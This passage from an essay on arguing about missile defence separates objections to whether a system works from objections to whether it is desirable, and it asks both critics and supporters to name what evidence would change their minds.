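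A critic who would oppose a system even if it worked has a desirability objection, and failed tests are not the reason for it. They may still cite the failures, but a supporter who wants to persuade them has to address arms races, lost jobs or whatever else they fear. Many critics, when asked whether they would support a system that worked, will say "it depends", and that can be the most useful answer if they say on what. Garwin's proposal for drones near North Korea, for example, showed which kind of defence he could accept.

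Supporters should answer the same questions in reverse. What result would show that the project doesn't work, and would you then give it up? General Abrahamson believed in miracles, so he would have had trouble naming such a result. George W. Bush decided in 2002 to go ahead with deployment despite mixed test results, so his officials might have struggled with the second question. Both sides should also have to name one fact that counts against their own position, because of the habit Jervis described.
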